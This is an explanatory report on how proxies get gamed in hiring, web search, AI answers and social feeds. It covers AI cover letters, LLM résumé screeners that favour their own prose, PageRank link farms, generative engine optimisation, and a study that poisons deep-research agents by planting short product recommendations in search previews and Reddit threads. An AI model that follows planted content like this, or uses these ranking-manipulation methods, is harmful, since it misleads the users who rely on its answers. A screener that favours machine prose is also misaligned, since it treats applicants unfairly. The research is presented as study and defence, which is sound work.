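Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same website over a narrower period and with a different measure. On 19 April 2023, Freelancer.com launched a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Everyone on the more expensive membership plans got it at the same time, and workers on the cheaper plans, who did not get it, served as the comparison group. The researchers had 5 million proposals for over 100,000 jobs in web programming and internet marketing. They measured tailoring by the overlap in keywords between proposal and advert.

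Using the tool raised a proposal's tailoring by 1.36 standard deviations. It also seemed to raise the chance of a callback (a private message from the employer) by 3.56 percentage points from a base of 7.02 percent. That estimate is uncertain, and the gain tapered off after two months, which is consistent with employers learning to discount what they read. Workers whose earlier proposals were the least tailored improved the most.

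Across the market, the correlation between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51 per cent after the launch, and the correlation with job offers fell by 79 per cent. The tool had written only 17 per cent of the proposals, but an employer who can't tell which ones has to discount them all.

The 51 per cent fall is less reliable than the study's other results, because it compares the market before and after the launch without using the workers who lacked access as a comparison group. OpenAI had released GPT-4 five weeks before the launch, which may explain some of the fall. The two studies agree on the direction, but both use data from the same website, so they can't count as independent evidence about salaried jobs, where employers see applicants' degrees and work histories and usually meet them.

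### When AI help reveals skill

So far, AI has helped weaker applicants catch up. Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, show that the opposite can also happen, depending on who gains most from the tool. In their model, the quality of a letter is a sum:

quality = effort + expertise + AI boost + noise

The employer wants to know an applicant's expertise but sees only the quality of the letter, which reflects both expertise and help from AI. If AI improved every letter by the same amount and the employer knew this, the employer would lose no information, because the letters would rank in the same order. The ranking becomes a less reliable guide to expertise when AI helps some applicants more than others.

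Let expertise and noise each have a variance of 1. Everyone puts in the same effort in this model, so it drops out. Without AI, letter quality accounts for half of the variation in expertise, as with the noisy score in the first section. Now add a boost with a variance of 2. The share that letter quality explains is

(1 + *c*)² / (4 + 2*c*)

where *c* is the covariance between expertise and boost, a measure of how far experts gain more than others. If the boost has nothing to do with expertise, *c* is 0 and the share drops to a quarter. At *c* = −1, beginners gain just enough to close the gap and the share is zero, which is the case of the free letter again. At *c* = 1, experts gain much more than beginners and the share rises to two-thirds, so the employer learns more than before AI existed. With these numbers, *c* has to exceed about 0.62 for AI to help, so a slight advantage for experts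 is not enough.

The researchers then measured this in experiments in spring and summer 2023. They recruited 343 people to write pitches, half of them job applications in data science or management consulting and half proposals for start-ups. Each person wrote about a field they had worked in and one they hadn't, first alone and then with ChatGPT. Another 801 people with experience of hiring or investing judged how likely each writer was to be an expert.

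Pitches written with ChatGPT were better and more alike, and screening errors rose by 4 to 9 per cent on average. The evidence for this increase is moderate. Evaluators' uncertainty and the logarithm of their squared error both rose, but the squared error itself barely changed (0.31 compared with 0.30), and that difference could easily be chance.

The average also combines two opposite effects. For writers from English-speaking countries, the logarithmic measure implies that errors rose by nearly a fifth. For writers from other countries, errors fell by about 16 per cent, because ChatGPT helped experts in that group more than non-experts. Cowgill and colleagues suggest that a Polish teacher, for example, knows the English terms used in the education business and can use ChatGPT to produce a good pitch about it, while a Pole from another trade cannot. The evaluators' uncertainty did not improve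 in the same way, so this result is promising but not settled. It also depends on a 2023 chatbot that needed a knowledgeable user. A newer one may supply the terms itself, which would shrink the experts' advantage.

Simpler help with writing may also make letters more informative. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) cites an experiment by Wiles and colleagues with a tool that mostly corrected spelling and grammar. The tool made résumés clearer, which got more applicants hired, and according to Cui and colleagues, employers were no less satisfied with the people they hired. A tool like this reduces the noise in the sum above.

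### What employers use instead

Employers who trust letters less need other information about applicants. In the experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, evaluators offered 6 to 9 per cent more for better information, such as a background check, when the writer had used ChatGPT. This came to about $2 more per pitch. The evaluators knew which pitches involved ChatGPT, but real employers usually don't. In a follow-up survey, recruiters most often named interviews as their preferred alternative.

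On Freelancer.com, the obvious substitute for the cover letter was a worker's record on the site. Cui and colleagues found that the correlation between review scores and callbacks rose by 5 per cent. Galdin and Silbert found a larger shift, with the value of a one-standard-deviation improvement in reputation rising from about $28 to $46. A history of finished jobs is harder to produce than a letter, but newcomers don't have one. Capable beginners used to stand out by writing a good proposal, which worked less well in 2024.

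New hiring signals can also be gamed. Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring* describes research on whether firms can learn about applicants from their choice between an AI and a human interviewer. The researchers separately model applicants who know that the firm uses this choice and applicants who don't. The distinction matters because applicants who know can change their choice with almost no effort.

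### When the screener is a language model

These studies all used human readers, but many employers now have a language model read applications first, and it may favour prose like its own. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested this with 2,245 human-written résumés from before chatbots were common. They removed the short summary at the top of each résumé and had nine language models each write a new one of typical length from the rest. Each model then compared two summaries of the same candidate, its own and a rival one, and picked the one it judged stronger.

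The larger models chose their own summaries more often than the human ones, by a margin of 67 to 82 percentage points after adjustment for writing quality. GPT-4o's margin of 82 points means that it chose its own summary 91 times in 100 and the human one 9 times. The adjustment relied on measurable features such as length, tone and grammar, which may not capture everything that makes a summary good. The researchers also asked human readers to compare some of the pairs. Three large models still tended to choose their own summary where the readers had preferred the human one.

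The term "self-preference" is only partly accurate, because much of the gap between human and machine summaries looks like a general preference for machine-written prose. The models' preference for their own summaries was much weaker and less consistent when the alternative came from another language model. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over GPT-4o's by 12 per cent after adjustment, but GPT-4o favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own. Measured against human judgements of quality, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model.

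Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlists in 24 occupations. Each pool had five candidates, each entered twice, once with the human summary and once with one written by the screening model. The model then chose four of the ten entries. It was 23 to 60 per cent more likely to shortlist entries with its own summary than those with the human one, and the gaps were largest in fields such as sales and accounting. Real pools don't contain every applicant twice, and real screeners see more than a summary, so the advantage in an actual job search could be quite different.

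The researchers tried two fixes. In one, they told the screening model not to consider whether a person or an AI had written the résumé. In the other, they took a majority vote among the screening model and two very small models that showed little or no preference for their own writing.

| Preference for own summary over a human one | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fix | 82% | 79% | 72% |
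| Instruction to ignore who wrote it | 61% | 30% | 60% |
| Majority vote | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote showed less self-preference, but it lets two weak models outvote a strong one. Choosing candidates at random would show no self-preference, so an employer should also check that the panel still identifies good candidates.

### Newer models and the full application

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test with newer models. It used eleven models as writers and nine as screeners, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. For each of ten real job adverts, the models wrote cover letters for fifty real CVs, and the screeners scored the letters from 1 to 10. Models wrote every letter, so the test compares AI tools with each other, not with applicants who write their own letters.

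When the screeners saw only the letter, those written by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest, at 0.45 points above the average, and those by the small Llama-3.1-8B scored lowest, at 0.53 points below. When the screeners also saw the CV, the largest average advantage for any writer fell to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash then favoured its own letters most, by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no preference for its own.

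To test whether such small differences could keep anyone from getting an interview, the researchers gave the 25 stronger candidates for each job letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. In the worst combination, about two of the 25 stronger candidates, on average across the nine screeners, lost their place to a weaker one because of the choice of model. About two more would have lost theirs even if everyone had used the same model, because adding letters reshuffles the scores. On average, then, the choice of model did no more damage than this ordinary inconsistency. With GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek V3.2 as the screener, however, the worst combination displaced about three of the 25.

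The two lowest-ranked writers were small models that run on a laptop, and Pagan and colleagues worry about applicants who can't pay for anything better. The free versions of commercial chatbots lessen that concern.

Their most useful finding for employers may be the reason for the screeners' preferences. When the screeners saw only letters, they rewarded similarity to the job advert far more than any other feature. This is the same tailoring that human employers on Freelancer.com had learned to discount within a year or two, but a language model that screens applications has no such experience unless somebody feeds back how earlier hires turned out.

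### Giving every applicant the same help

An employer could reduce the effect of applicants' unequal tools by polishing every résumé itself. *Two Tickets are Better than One* (Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the employer run each résumé through its own language model and consider the result alongside the version the applicant sent.

The proposal rests on an experiment in which researchers used an open-source screening program to score 100 technology résumés, half from people in the right occupation and half from people in others. For a product manager job, the unqualified group scored about as well as qualified people who had used no AI once GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or DeepSeek-V3 had rewritten their résumés. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 barely helped, and a second rewrite by the same model added little.

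The scheme extends that last result to rewrites by different models, assuming that each rewrite replaces the style of the original résumé. For example, two equally qualified applicants might have plain résumés that would both score 75, with a cutoff of 80. One uses a good model and submits a résumé that scores 83, while the other submits the plain version and fails. If the employer also rewrites each résumé and counts the higher score, and its rewrite adds 7 points to a plain résumé and almost nothing to a polished one, the second applicant reaches 82 and both pass. Lowering the cutoff to 75 would also let the second applicant pass, but it would let through any unqualified person whose résumé a good model had raised from 68 to 76.

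Cohen and colleagues prove that the second version makes hiring fairer and more accurate when the employer refuses to accept anyone unqualified and, within that limit, tries to accept as many qualified people as possible. As the number of rewrites grows, the difference between applicants with good and bad tools disappears. The proof assumes that the tools change only style, not facts such as experience and degrees, and an applicant whose chatbot invents a job would still benefit.

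The scheme removes the differences in polish that come from unequal tools, but employers still can't see the effort that once separated able applicants from the rest. They have to judge by the facts that remain in the résumé.

### Guessing what the software wants

Applicants may change how they present themselves, as well as how they write, when they expect AI to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) found that people present themselves as more analytical, and play down emotion and intuition, when they believe AI is assessing them. The research comprised twelve studies with 13,342 participants, according to the University of St. Gallen's *Artificial intelligence assessment changes human behaviour*.

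PsyPost's *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (2026) attributes this behavior to a common belief that machines understand only facts and numbers. In the game between Jury and Contestant, the Contestant sees the rule before responding, but these applicants responded to a rule they had only imagined. The software may not have rewarded analytical people at all.

Some laws require employers to tell applicants about AI assessment, but the notice itself may change how applicants answer. A nurse who hides her warmth because she thinks the software won't reward it could lose a job for which warmth matters. If every applicant shifted by the same amount, the ranking would stay the same, so the damage depends on how much applicants differ in their guesses about the software.

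## Web search: from link counting to AI answers

The owner of a web page can change the page and search for it a few days later to see whether it has moved, while most job applicants can only guess what an employer's software rewards. Search engines are meant to find pages that help the person searching, and they have relied on proxies such as the words on the page, the links that point to it and, more recently, a language model's judgement of the text. Page owners have learned to raise their scores on all three.

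### Why links worked

Early search engines ranked pages mostly by their words, which the page's owner controlled. Links from other sites were harder to influence because the owners of those sites had to add them. In the mid-1990s, people adding links had no reason to think about rankings, so they linked to pages they expected their readers to want. Many of their judgements were poor, and some people linked to pages to mock them, but the errors of thousands of people who didn't know each other partly cancelled out.

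Sergey Brin and Larry Page published PageRank in 1998, while they were building Google. It counts links but also considers who is linking. A link is worth more if it comes from a page with a high score, and less if that page has many other links:

PR(*A*) = (1 − *d*) + *d* × [PR(*T*₁)/C(*T*₁) + … + PR(*T*ₙ)/C(*T*ₙ)]

Here *T*₁ to *T*ₙ are the pages that link to page *A*, C(*T*) is the number of links on page *T*, and *d* is a damping factor, usually 0.85. Every score depends on other scores, so the program starts with a guess for each page and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. Brin and Page explained the scores by imagining a surfer who follows a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise gets bored and jumps to a random page. Pages that the surfer lands on more often have higher scores.

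### A farm of 100 pages

The random jump gives every page a score of at least 0.15, even if nobody links to it. A spammer can therefore create 100 new pages, each with a single link to the same online shop, and collect their minimum scores. Each page passes on 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275, so the shop's score is

0.15 + 100 × 0.1275 = 12.9

That is 86 times the minimum. On a web where every page links to something, the average score is 1, so the shop's score is now far above average even though no outsider has linked to it.

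The shop can do better still by linking back to the 100 pages. If *S* is the shop's score and *F* is the score of each farm page, then

*F* = 0.15 + 0.85 × *S*/100

*S* = 0.15 + 0.85 × 100 × *F*

The solution is *S* ≈ 46.5, or 310 times the minimum. The spammer hasn't added any pages, but the shop now gets back part of the score it passes on.

Link spam is an example of the causal form of Goodhart's law. Good pages used to attract links, but the spammer creates the links directly. Cost also matters, because parents who fill an attic with books have to pay for each one, while an extra web page costs almost nothing and raises the shop's score as much as the one before it.

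### TrustRank, Panda and Penguin

In 2004, Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed TrustRank, which removes the 0.15 that PageRank gives every page. People inspect a small set of sites, and only those they judge good receive a starting score. In the original experiment, they inspected 1,250 sites and chose 178. Trust then passes along links much as scores do in PageRank. The 100 farm pages would have nothing to pass on unless a trusted site linked to them, directly or through other sites.

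Spammers therefore needed links from reputable sites. They posted links in blog comments, paid site owners to add them, broke into sites to insert them, and bought domain names that respectable organisations had let lapse. In 2005, the major search engines introduced "nofollow", a tag for links that they should not count as recommendations. Bloggers could use it to stop comment spam from improving a site's ranking.

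Google made two larger changes in the following decade. The Panda update of February 2011 lowered the ranking of sites with thin or copied content, including "content farms" that published cheaply produced articles on whatever people were searching for. Google said the update noticeably affected about 12 per cent of searches. The Penguin update of April 2012 targeted keyword stuffing and artificial links, and affected about 3 per cent of searches in English.

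Because Penguin could lower a site's ranking for having bad links, a business could try to harm a competitor by pointing bad links at its site. Google soon gave site owners a tool for disowning links, and in 2016 it changed Penguin to mostly ignore bad links instead of demoting the sites that received them. This is safer for innocent sites, but a spammer who gets caught loses only the ranking boost from those links.

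Once links and thin articles became less reliable, spammers had more reason to publish pages that looked like real advice. Product reviews suited them because they could include *affiliate links*, which earn the site a commission when a reader clicks one and buys something.

### A year of product reviews

Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024), in *Is Google Getting Worse?*, tracked the results for 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They saved the top 20 results from Bing, DuckDuckGo and Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results. They collected 6.6 million results in total, first in August 2022 and then about every two weeks from late October until September 2023.

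For comparison, they ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a research search engine that covers 200 million popular web pages. ChatNoir uses BM25, a standard formula that scores a page by how often it contains the search terms, giving extra weight to rare words and adjusting for page length. BM25 ignores links and clicks. They also analysed 79 million English pages from the same collection without searching it, to see what the web in general looked like.

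| | Google (through Startpage) | Bing | DuckDuckGo | ChatNoir | Pages in general |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with affiliate links | 29% | 42% | 41% | 18% | 2.35% |
| Pages that look like reviews | 54% | 59% | 59% | 39% | 7% |
| Spam among the most common sites | 9% | 23% | 31% | 3% | not measured |

According to the paper's abstract, most search results use affiliate marketing, but the first row shows that a large minority do. The comparison with pages in general also exaggerates the problem, because people who search for the best headphones want reviews, which often carry affiliate links. ChatNoir is a better comparison, but it also found fewer reviews. Dividing the first row by the second roughly corrects for this, and gives 0.54 for Google, 0.46 for ChatNoir and 0.71 for Bing. By this measure, Google was much closer to ChatNoir than to Bing.

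ChatNoir also benefits because nobody tries to rank well on it. Spammers design their pages for Google and Bing, so some of their tricks don't work on a system that only counts words. If millions of people used ChatNoir, spammers would stuff their pages with keywords, and its results would probably get worse quickly.

### What the top results had in common

Bevendorff and colleagues averaged the features of the pages at each of the 20 positions. Pages nearer the top had more affiliate links, and their text was longer, easier to read and more repetitive. Several of these relationships were almost perfectly linear, with correlations of up to 0.99.

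That high correlation describes 20 averages, each taken over pages that vary enormously, so it doesn't mean that affiliate links almost decide the ranking. For most of the year, pages had about 0.2 fewer affiliate links on average for each place further down the results. Bevendorff and colleagues say that their features can't predict where an individual page will rank. The correlation also doesn't show that search engines reward affiliate links, because sites that earn commissions have more reason to pay for search optimisation, which would produce the same pattern.

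The evidence on writing quality is weaker than the evidence on affiliate links. One measure was the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and review pages with affiliate links had the lowest values. But the top pages were longer, and this ratio normally falls as a text gets longer because writers repeat themselves. Shoppers may also want simple language. The researchers read some of the pages and described lists of products with a little filler text under each, but they didn't ask users whether the pages had helped.

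The researchers also sorted the most common sites by hand. Only one of the 45 on Startpage was a dedicated review site that did serious testing, while 14 were magazines or newspapers that reviewed products on the side. The two who did the sorting agreed in 76 per cent of cases. Several of their disagreements were about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and others were about whether it was a review farm or spam.

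### What Google's updates achieved

During the year, Google made eleven substantial changes to its ranking, including three aimed at product reviews and three at "helpful content". Spam sites often disappeared from the results within two weeks of a change. Two updates in August and September 2022 had the largest effect. Affiliate pages then slowly recovered in the results until the next update, and new spam sites replaced the old ones. Some of the new sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to mass-produced pages built from Amazon's search results.

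Google's results contained somewhat less affiliate spam at the end of the year than at the start. Bing improved more, but it started from a worse position. Between February and August 2023, it cut the number of affiliate links on its most link-heavy pages by almost 70 per cent. However, vocabulary became less varied in all three engines' results.

When the study appeared in January 2024, Google replied that it looked narrowly at product reviews and did not reflect overall search quality. Google also pointed out that the researchers had found its results improving and better than its competitors'. Both points are fair. Spam is especially profitable in product reviews, and all the searches were in English. The researchers also collected Google's results only through Startpage, and these may differ from what Google shows its own users.

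The measurements also predate a large change in March 2024, when Google announced new spam policies and a ranking update. Google later said that these and earlier efforts had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in its results by 45 per cent. The company calculated that figure from its own proxy and did not publish enough detail for outsiders to repeat the measurement.

### Where Google draws the line

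Google can't treat all optimisation as spam. Bevendorff and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 80 per cent of web pages use some form of it, and a clear heading or a fast-loading page helps readers as well as rankings. Under its published policies, Google judges a technique by its purpose and by whether it adds anything for users.

Some of its rules forbid plain deception, such as showing one page to the search engine and another to visitors, or hiding white text on a white background, a trick some job applicants also use. Both are adversarial gaming in this report's terms.

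Other rules depend on the circumstances. Paying for a link is link spam unless the link carries a "nofollow" or "sponsored" tag, which stops it from passing on ranking credit. An affiliate site is acceptable if it offers original reviews, testing or price comparisons, but not if it copies the shop's descriptions. Producing many pages with AI is spam if the main purpose is to influence rankings and the pages offer little to users. Google applies that test however the pages were made, even if people wrote them.

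A site owner's purpose is hard to observe, and two owners can make the same change for different reasons. Whether it is wrong to make a permitted change that only raises a page's ranking is a separate ethical question.

In May 2026, Google extended its definition of spam to AI answers. Schwartz's *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode* presents the old and new definitions side by side. The old one covered attempts to deceive users or to manipulate search systems "into ranking content highly". The new one uses the phrase "featuring content prominently" and includes attempts to manipulate generative AI responses as an example. AI Overviews are summaries Google places above its results, and AI Mode answers questions in conversation. Neither ranks pages in the old sense, since a page may supply the answer or go unmentioned.

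The same month, Google (2026) announced a guide for site owners who want their sites to appear in these answers. The guide recommends distinctive content and says that ordinary search optimisation remains the foundation. It is also meant to correct misconceptions about special techniques for AI.

### Renting a good reputation

Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on the same site. The site's quality is a reasonable proxy when nobody has linked to the page yet, but relying on it lets the owners of respected sites charge others to publish there. A medical site can host someone else's page about the "best casinos", and the page will rank higher than it would on its own. People in the search business call this *parasite SEO* (SEO stands for search engine optimisation).

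Bevendorff and colleagues had also noticed that the most common newcomers among the top sites in their study were magazines, which suggested to them that adding a separate, low-quality review section was a profitable strategy. Google banned what it called "site reputation abuse" in March 2024 and widened the rule that November. When a human reviewer decided that a section of a site broke the rule, Google could apply a *manual action* that lowered the section's ranking or removed it from the results.

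Publishers objected that they had long earned money from coupons, sponsored articles and product links made with commercial partners. In April 2025, several European media associations asked the European Commission to step in, according to MLex's *Google’s 'site reputation abuse' policy infringes EU's DMA, publishers say* (2025). The associations complained of opaque penalties and inconsistent enforcement. The Current reported that the German media company ActMeraki also filed a complaint that month.

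The Commission opened an investigation in November 2025 under the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that requires the largest online platforms to treat businesses fairly. It said the policy appeared to affect a "common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy* (2025). Google called the investigation misguided. A breach of the DMA can cost a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide annual revenue, and in May 2026 Google offered to change how it ranked news content, according to The Next Web's *Google offers EU concessions on news-search ranking* (2026).

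Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), published on 28 August, made enforcement depend on where the searcher is. Manual actions continue as before outside the European Economic Area (EEA), which is the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein, but since 30 August they have not affected what people in the EEA see. There, Google may instead separate the affected section from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.

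The Express Tribune's *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reported that a Commission spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor the new version. "Repeal" is too strong, because a separated section can still lose the advantage of its host's reputation. Google was already ranking some sections independently in 2024, which its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) said was not a demotion. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) notes that the change is narrower than some publishers had hoped, since it leaves the automatic ranking systems alone. By contrast, *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from the US technology think tank ITIF, treats the change as a harm to users caused by the law.

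A small example shows what Google has given up. Suppose that a respected host brings a casino page 10 extra visitors an hour, and that Google has an even chance of noticing. If Google only separates the page, the publisher can expect to gain 5 visitors and has nothing to lose by trying. If Google also removes the 15 visitors the page would have attracted on its own merits, the expected result is

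0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 15 = −2.5

so the publisher does better by refusing the casino's money. But the penalty costs an honest coupon section just as much when a reviewer makes a mistake, and the publishers' complaint was that reviewers made many. Google had faced the same choice with Penguin, and there too it ended up mostly removing the advantage instead of punishing the site.

The policy now explains that reviewers consider whether the section's design and quality match the rest of the site, who takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. A coupon section is probably acceptable if the publisher selects the offers, links to them from its articles and handles complaints. A freelancer's cooking section with original interviews and clearly marked affiliate links is probably acceptable too. An unsigned article about cannabis oil on a business site is probably unacceptable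 if no menu links to it and a marketplace supplied the text.

These factors are proxies for editorial control, and some are easy to satisfy. A publisher can add its usual typeface and an editor's name to a rented page in an afternoon. Original interviews and real curation take more work and improve the page, so a reviewer who gives them more weight will encourage publishers to do that work.

### Getting cited in an AI answer

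An AI search engine usually finds web pages and has a language model write an answer from their text, citing a few of them. *Generative engine optimisation*, or GEO, means editing a page so that it appears in such answers. Pranjal Aggarwal and colleagues introduced the term in a 2023 paper, *GEO*. They had GPT-3.5 answer questions using the top five Google results, rewrote one of those pages in various ways and measured how the answer changed.

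The main measure was the share of the answer that cited the page, with earlier sentences counting more. Adding quotations, statistics or references raised this share by 30 to 40 per cent, while stuffing the page with keywords did not help. With five sources, a typical page starts with about 20 per cent of the answer, so a 40 per cent gain raises its share to about 28 per cent. This gain doesn't mean that 40 per cent more people visit the page.

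The shares add up to 100, so the other four pages together lose what this one gains. When all five pages added references, the page in fifth place more than doubled its share and the top page lost almost a third on average. GEO may therefore help small sites that rank badly in ordinary search, at least until the large ones copy them. Haritz Puerto and colleagues, however, found in *C-SEO Bench* (2025) that most such rewrites did little for a page's position or even harmed it. The gains also shrank as more competitors used the rewrites, as they did for applicants who added the same sentence to their résumés.

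In February 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain tested how easily he could get a false claim into AI answers. He published an article on his own website that ranked technology journalists by their talent for eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited a made-up championship. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI answers were repeating his claim, though Anthropic's Claude did not. Nobody else had written about the subject, so the systems had no other source to compare it with. A single page could have a similar effect on answers about a small company or a little-known doctor, which plenty of people ask about, but the test provides little evidence about popular questions such as which headphones to buy.

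### How much an edit gains

Researchers have usually tested each GEO method with their own data and language model. Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared 15 methods under the same conditions in *GEO-BENCH*, which is unrelated to the GEO-bench test questions that Aggarwal and colleagues released. Nimase's team gave a language model a request such as "I am looking for a blender" and up to ten product descriptions, and had it rank them. They then changed one description and had the model rank the list again. To keep the list's order from affecting the result, they shuffled it ten times and took the product's median rank. They repeated this for 729 products and other items.

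Some methods use the ranking model's internal weights to optimise a string of words, which is then added to the description. TAP works by trial and error, using a language model to propose additions, testing them on the ranking system and keeping the best. The simplest methods ask a language model to rewrite the description once, for example in a more authoritative tone, without using the ranking model. The researchers also had another language model judge whether each text contained material meant to influence a ranking. They set the threshold so that it wrongly flagged 6 per cent of the originals.

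| Change to the description | Places gained in a list of ten | Ranked first afterwards | Flagged by the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9% | 6% |
| Optimised string (StealthRank) | 0.3 | 17% | 100% |
| Authoritative rewrite | 0.7 | 18% | 10% |
| Rewrite that combines several styles | 1.1 | 31% | 31% |
| Trial and error on the ranking system (TAP) | 1.6 | 32% | 60% |

*Results with Llama-3.1-8B as the ranking model*

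The optimised strings did worst because they depend on the exact instructions the ranking model receives, which the researchers assumed an outsider wouldn't know. They also look like garbled text, so the judge caught nearly all the strings StealthRank produced. A seller can gain more from an ordinary rewrite, which takes one request to a chatbot.

The researchers then examined why StealthRank had looked so much better in earlier tests. They took the texts that StealthRank's own program had produced and scored them twice, once with that program's evaluation script and once with their own. The average gain fell from 0.25 to 0.05 on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first. In a list of ten, that is a drop from more than two places to less than half a place. The scripts differed in how they presented the products, worded the request and formatted the model's input, and only the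 researchers' script took a median over ten shuffled lists. Nimase and colleagues did not test these differences separately, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

A fivefold change with identical texts is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how well GEO works, including the original 40 per cent, which also measured something else. An agency selling GEO could quote whichever test makes its method look best. The order of the methods was more stable than the size of their gains, and stayed similar across four language models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B and GPT-4o-mini). These are all small models from 2024, and GPT-4o-mini was the hardest to influence, so the gains may well differ with the models that search companies use now.

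The rewrites also show how hard it is to tell manipulation from improvement. Adding quotations raised products by about one place when Llama ranked them, but lowered them by about as much when the ranking came from a different kind of program, which scores how well each text matches the request. The experiment had no human readers, so it can't show whether the quotations made the descriptions more useful. In *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) argue that checking facts doesn't help with this kind of GEO, because the rewritten page stays true to the original. It has more statistics, references and authoritative phrases, but so do many good pages.

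Their defence trains a small ranking program on pairs of pages, each an original and its optimised version, to prefer the original. Written guidelines then help the language model decide which of the remaining pages to rely on. The researchers report that this reduced the average success rate of seven GEO methods from 50.3 to 6.2 per cent, while the model continued to use 94 per cent of the ordinary evidence. However, the training always treats the original as the better page, so the defence could push a page down because its owner added a statistic that readers need.

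### Thirteen words on somebody else's page

A marketer who can't get their site into an AI answer can post on a site the engine already uses. *Deep-research agents* are programs that run many searches on a question and write a report with citations. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, all running on GPT-4o-mini. Between 17 and 23 per cent of the pages the agents retrieved came from sites where the public can post, most often Reddit.

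The agents also kept returning to the same pages, even when the questions were worded differently. OmniThink found the same YouTube video for 11 questions about comparing products. An outsider therefore doesn't need to predict the exact question, because one comment on a popular page can reach people who ask about the topic in many ways.

To test this without posting anything false online, the researchers intercepted the search results before they reached the agent. Whenever a chosen page appeared, they added about 13 words to its preview text, recommending a product or business that didn't exist.

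| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered page reached the agent | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Report named the invented product, when the page had reached the agent | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Report named the invented product, all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

The third row is the first multiplied by the second. The paper's abstract gives the second row's range, 38 to 51 per cent, but the third row is closer to what a marketer would get from altering one page. Success also varied by topic. The agents readily recommended an invented roadside assistance service, while STORM never recommended an invented cryptocurrency.

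The previews used in the test favoured the attacker. They were only about 25 words long, so the addition made up around a third of the altered text, and a real search engine might have shown a different part of the page. In a second test, the researchers added about 130 words to the end of full Reddit threads, altering three threads per topic. The reports still named the invented product in 18 to 31 per cent of runs. Neither test included human moderators, who might have deleted the comment before a search engine found it.

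After an early version of the paper appeared, several online communities, including one about medical supplements, reported that people were posting such comments to influence AI answers, and changed their moderation practices. The researchers then tested 460 questions based on real posts about supplements. With one altered page in the search results, Co-STORM recommended a nonexistent compound in 10 per cent of its reports.

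They could only count the sources that commercial agents cited for the same 176 questions, because attacking these agents would have required planting false claims on the live web. About 12 per cent of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research went to sites with public posts, compared with 0.4 per cent for OpenAI's Deep Research. OpenAI's low figure suggests that an agent can do without such sources, although its agent may have read some that it didn't cite.

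Filters that look for unnatural language failed here as well, because the planted sentences were more fluent than real comments. Blocking eight sites with public posts stopped the attack. According to the abstract, this degrades the reports, but Co-STORM's average quality score fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov caution that a language model gave these scores and that they mostly reflect how well a report is written. Someone trying to cancel a difficult broadband contract may learn more from a customer who has done it than from the company's own page, and a score for good writing would barely reflect the loss of that customer's advice.

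## Social feeds ranked by engagement

Search engineers spend much of their effort stopping page owners from raising the proxy, but on a social feed, most of that pressure comes from the company that runs it. Facebook, YouTube and X (formerly Twitter) decide what to show each user by predicting *engagement*, which covers clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. The companies say their target is to show people things they find worthwhile, and engagement is the proxy for it. But they also sell advertising, and people who stay longer see more of it, so ranking by engagement can benefit the companies even when it fails users.

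### How a post gets its score

When somebody opens a feed, a program collects candidate posts, and a machine-learning model estimates how likely this particular user is to like each one, reply to it, share it and so on. The program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁ × P(like) + *w*₂ × P(share) + *w*₃ × P(reply) + …

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but people at the company choose the weights. In March 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its formula, according to computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* (Knight First Amendment Institute). The formula counted a like as half a retweet and a reply as 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from CSMaP, a research centre at New York University. Twitter soon revised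 the formula, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* gives the new weight for a reply as 13.5.

That revision alone could reverse the order of two posts. Suppose a user is much more likely to like a friend's holiday photo than a political jibe, but slightly more likely to reply to the jibe.

| | Holiday photo | Political jibe |
|---|---|---|
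| Chance of a like (weight 0.5) | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of a retweet (weight 1) | 2% | 2% |
| Chance of a reply | 1% | 2% |
| Score if a reply counts 27 | 0.490 | 0.585 |
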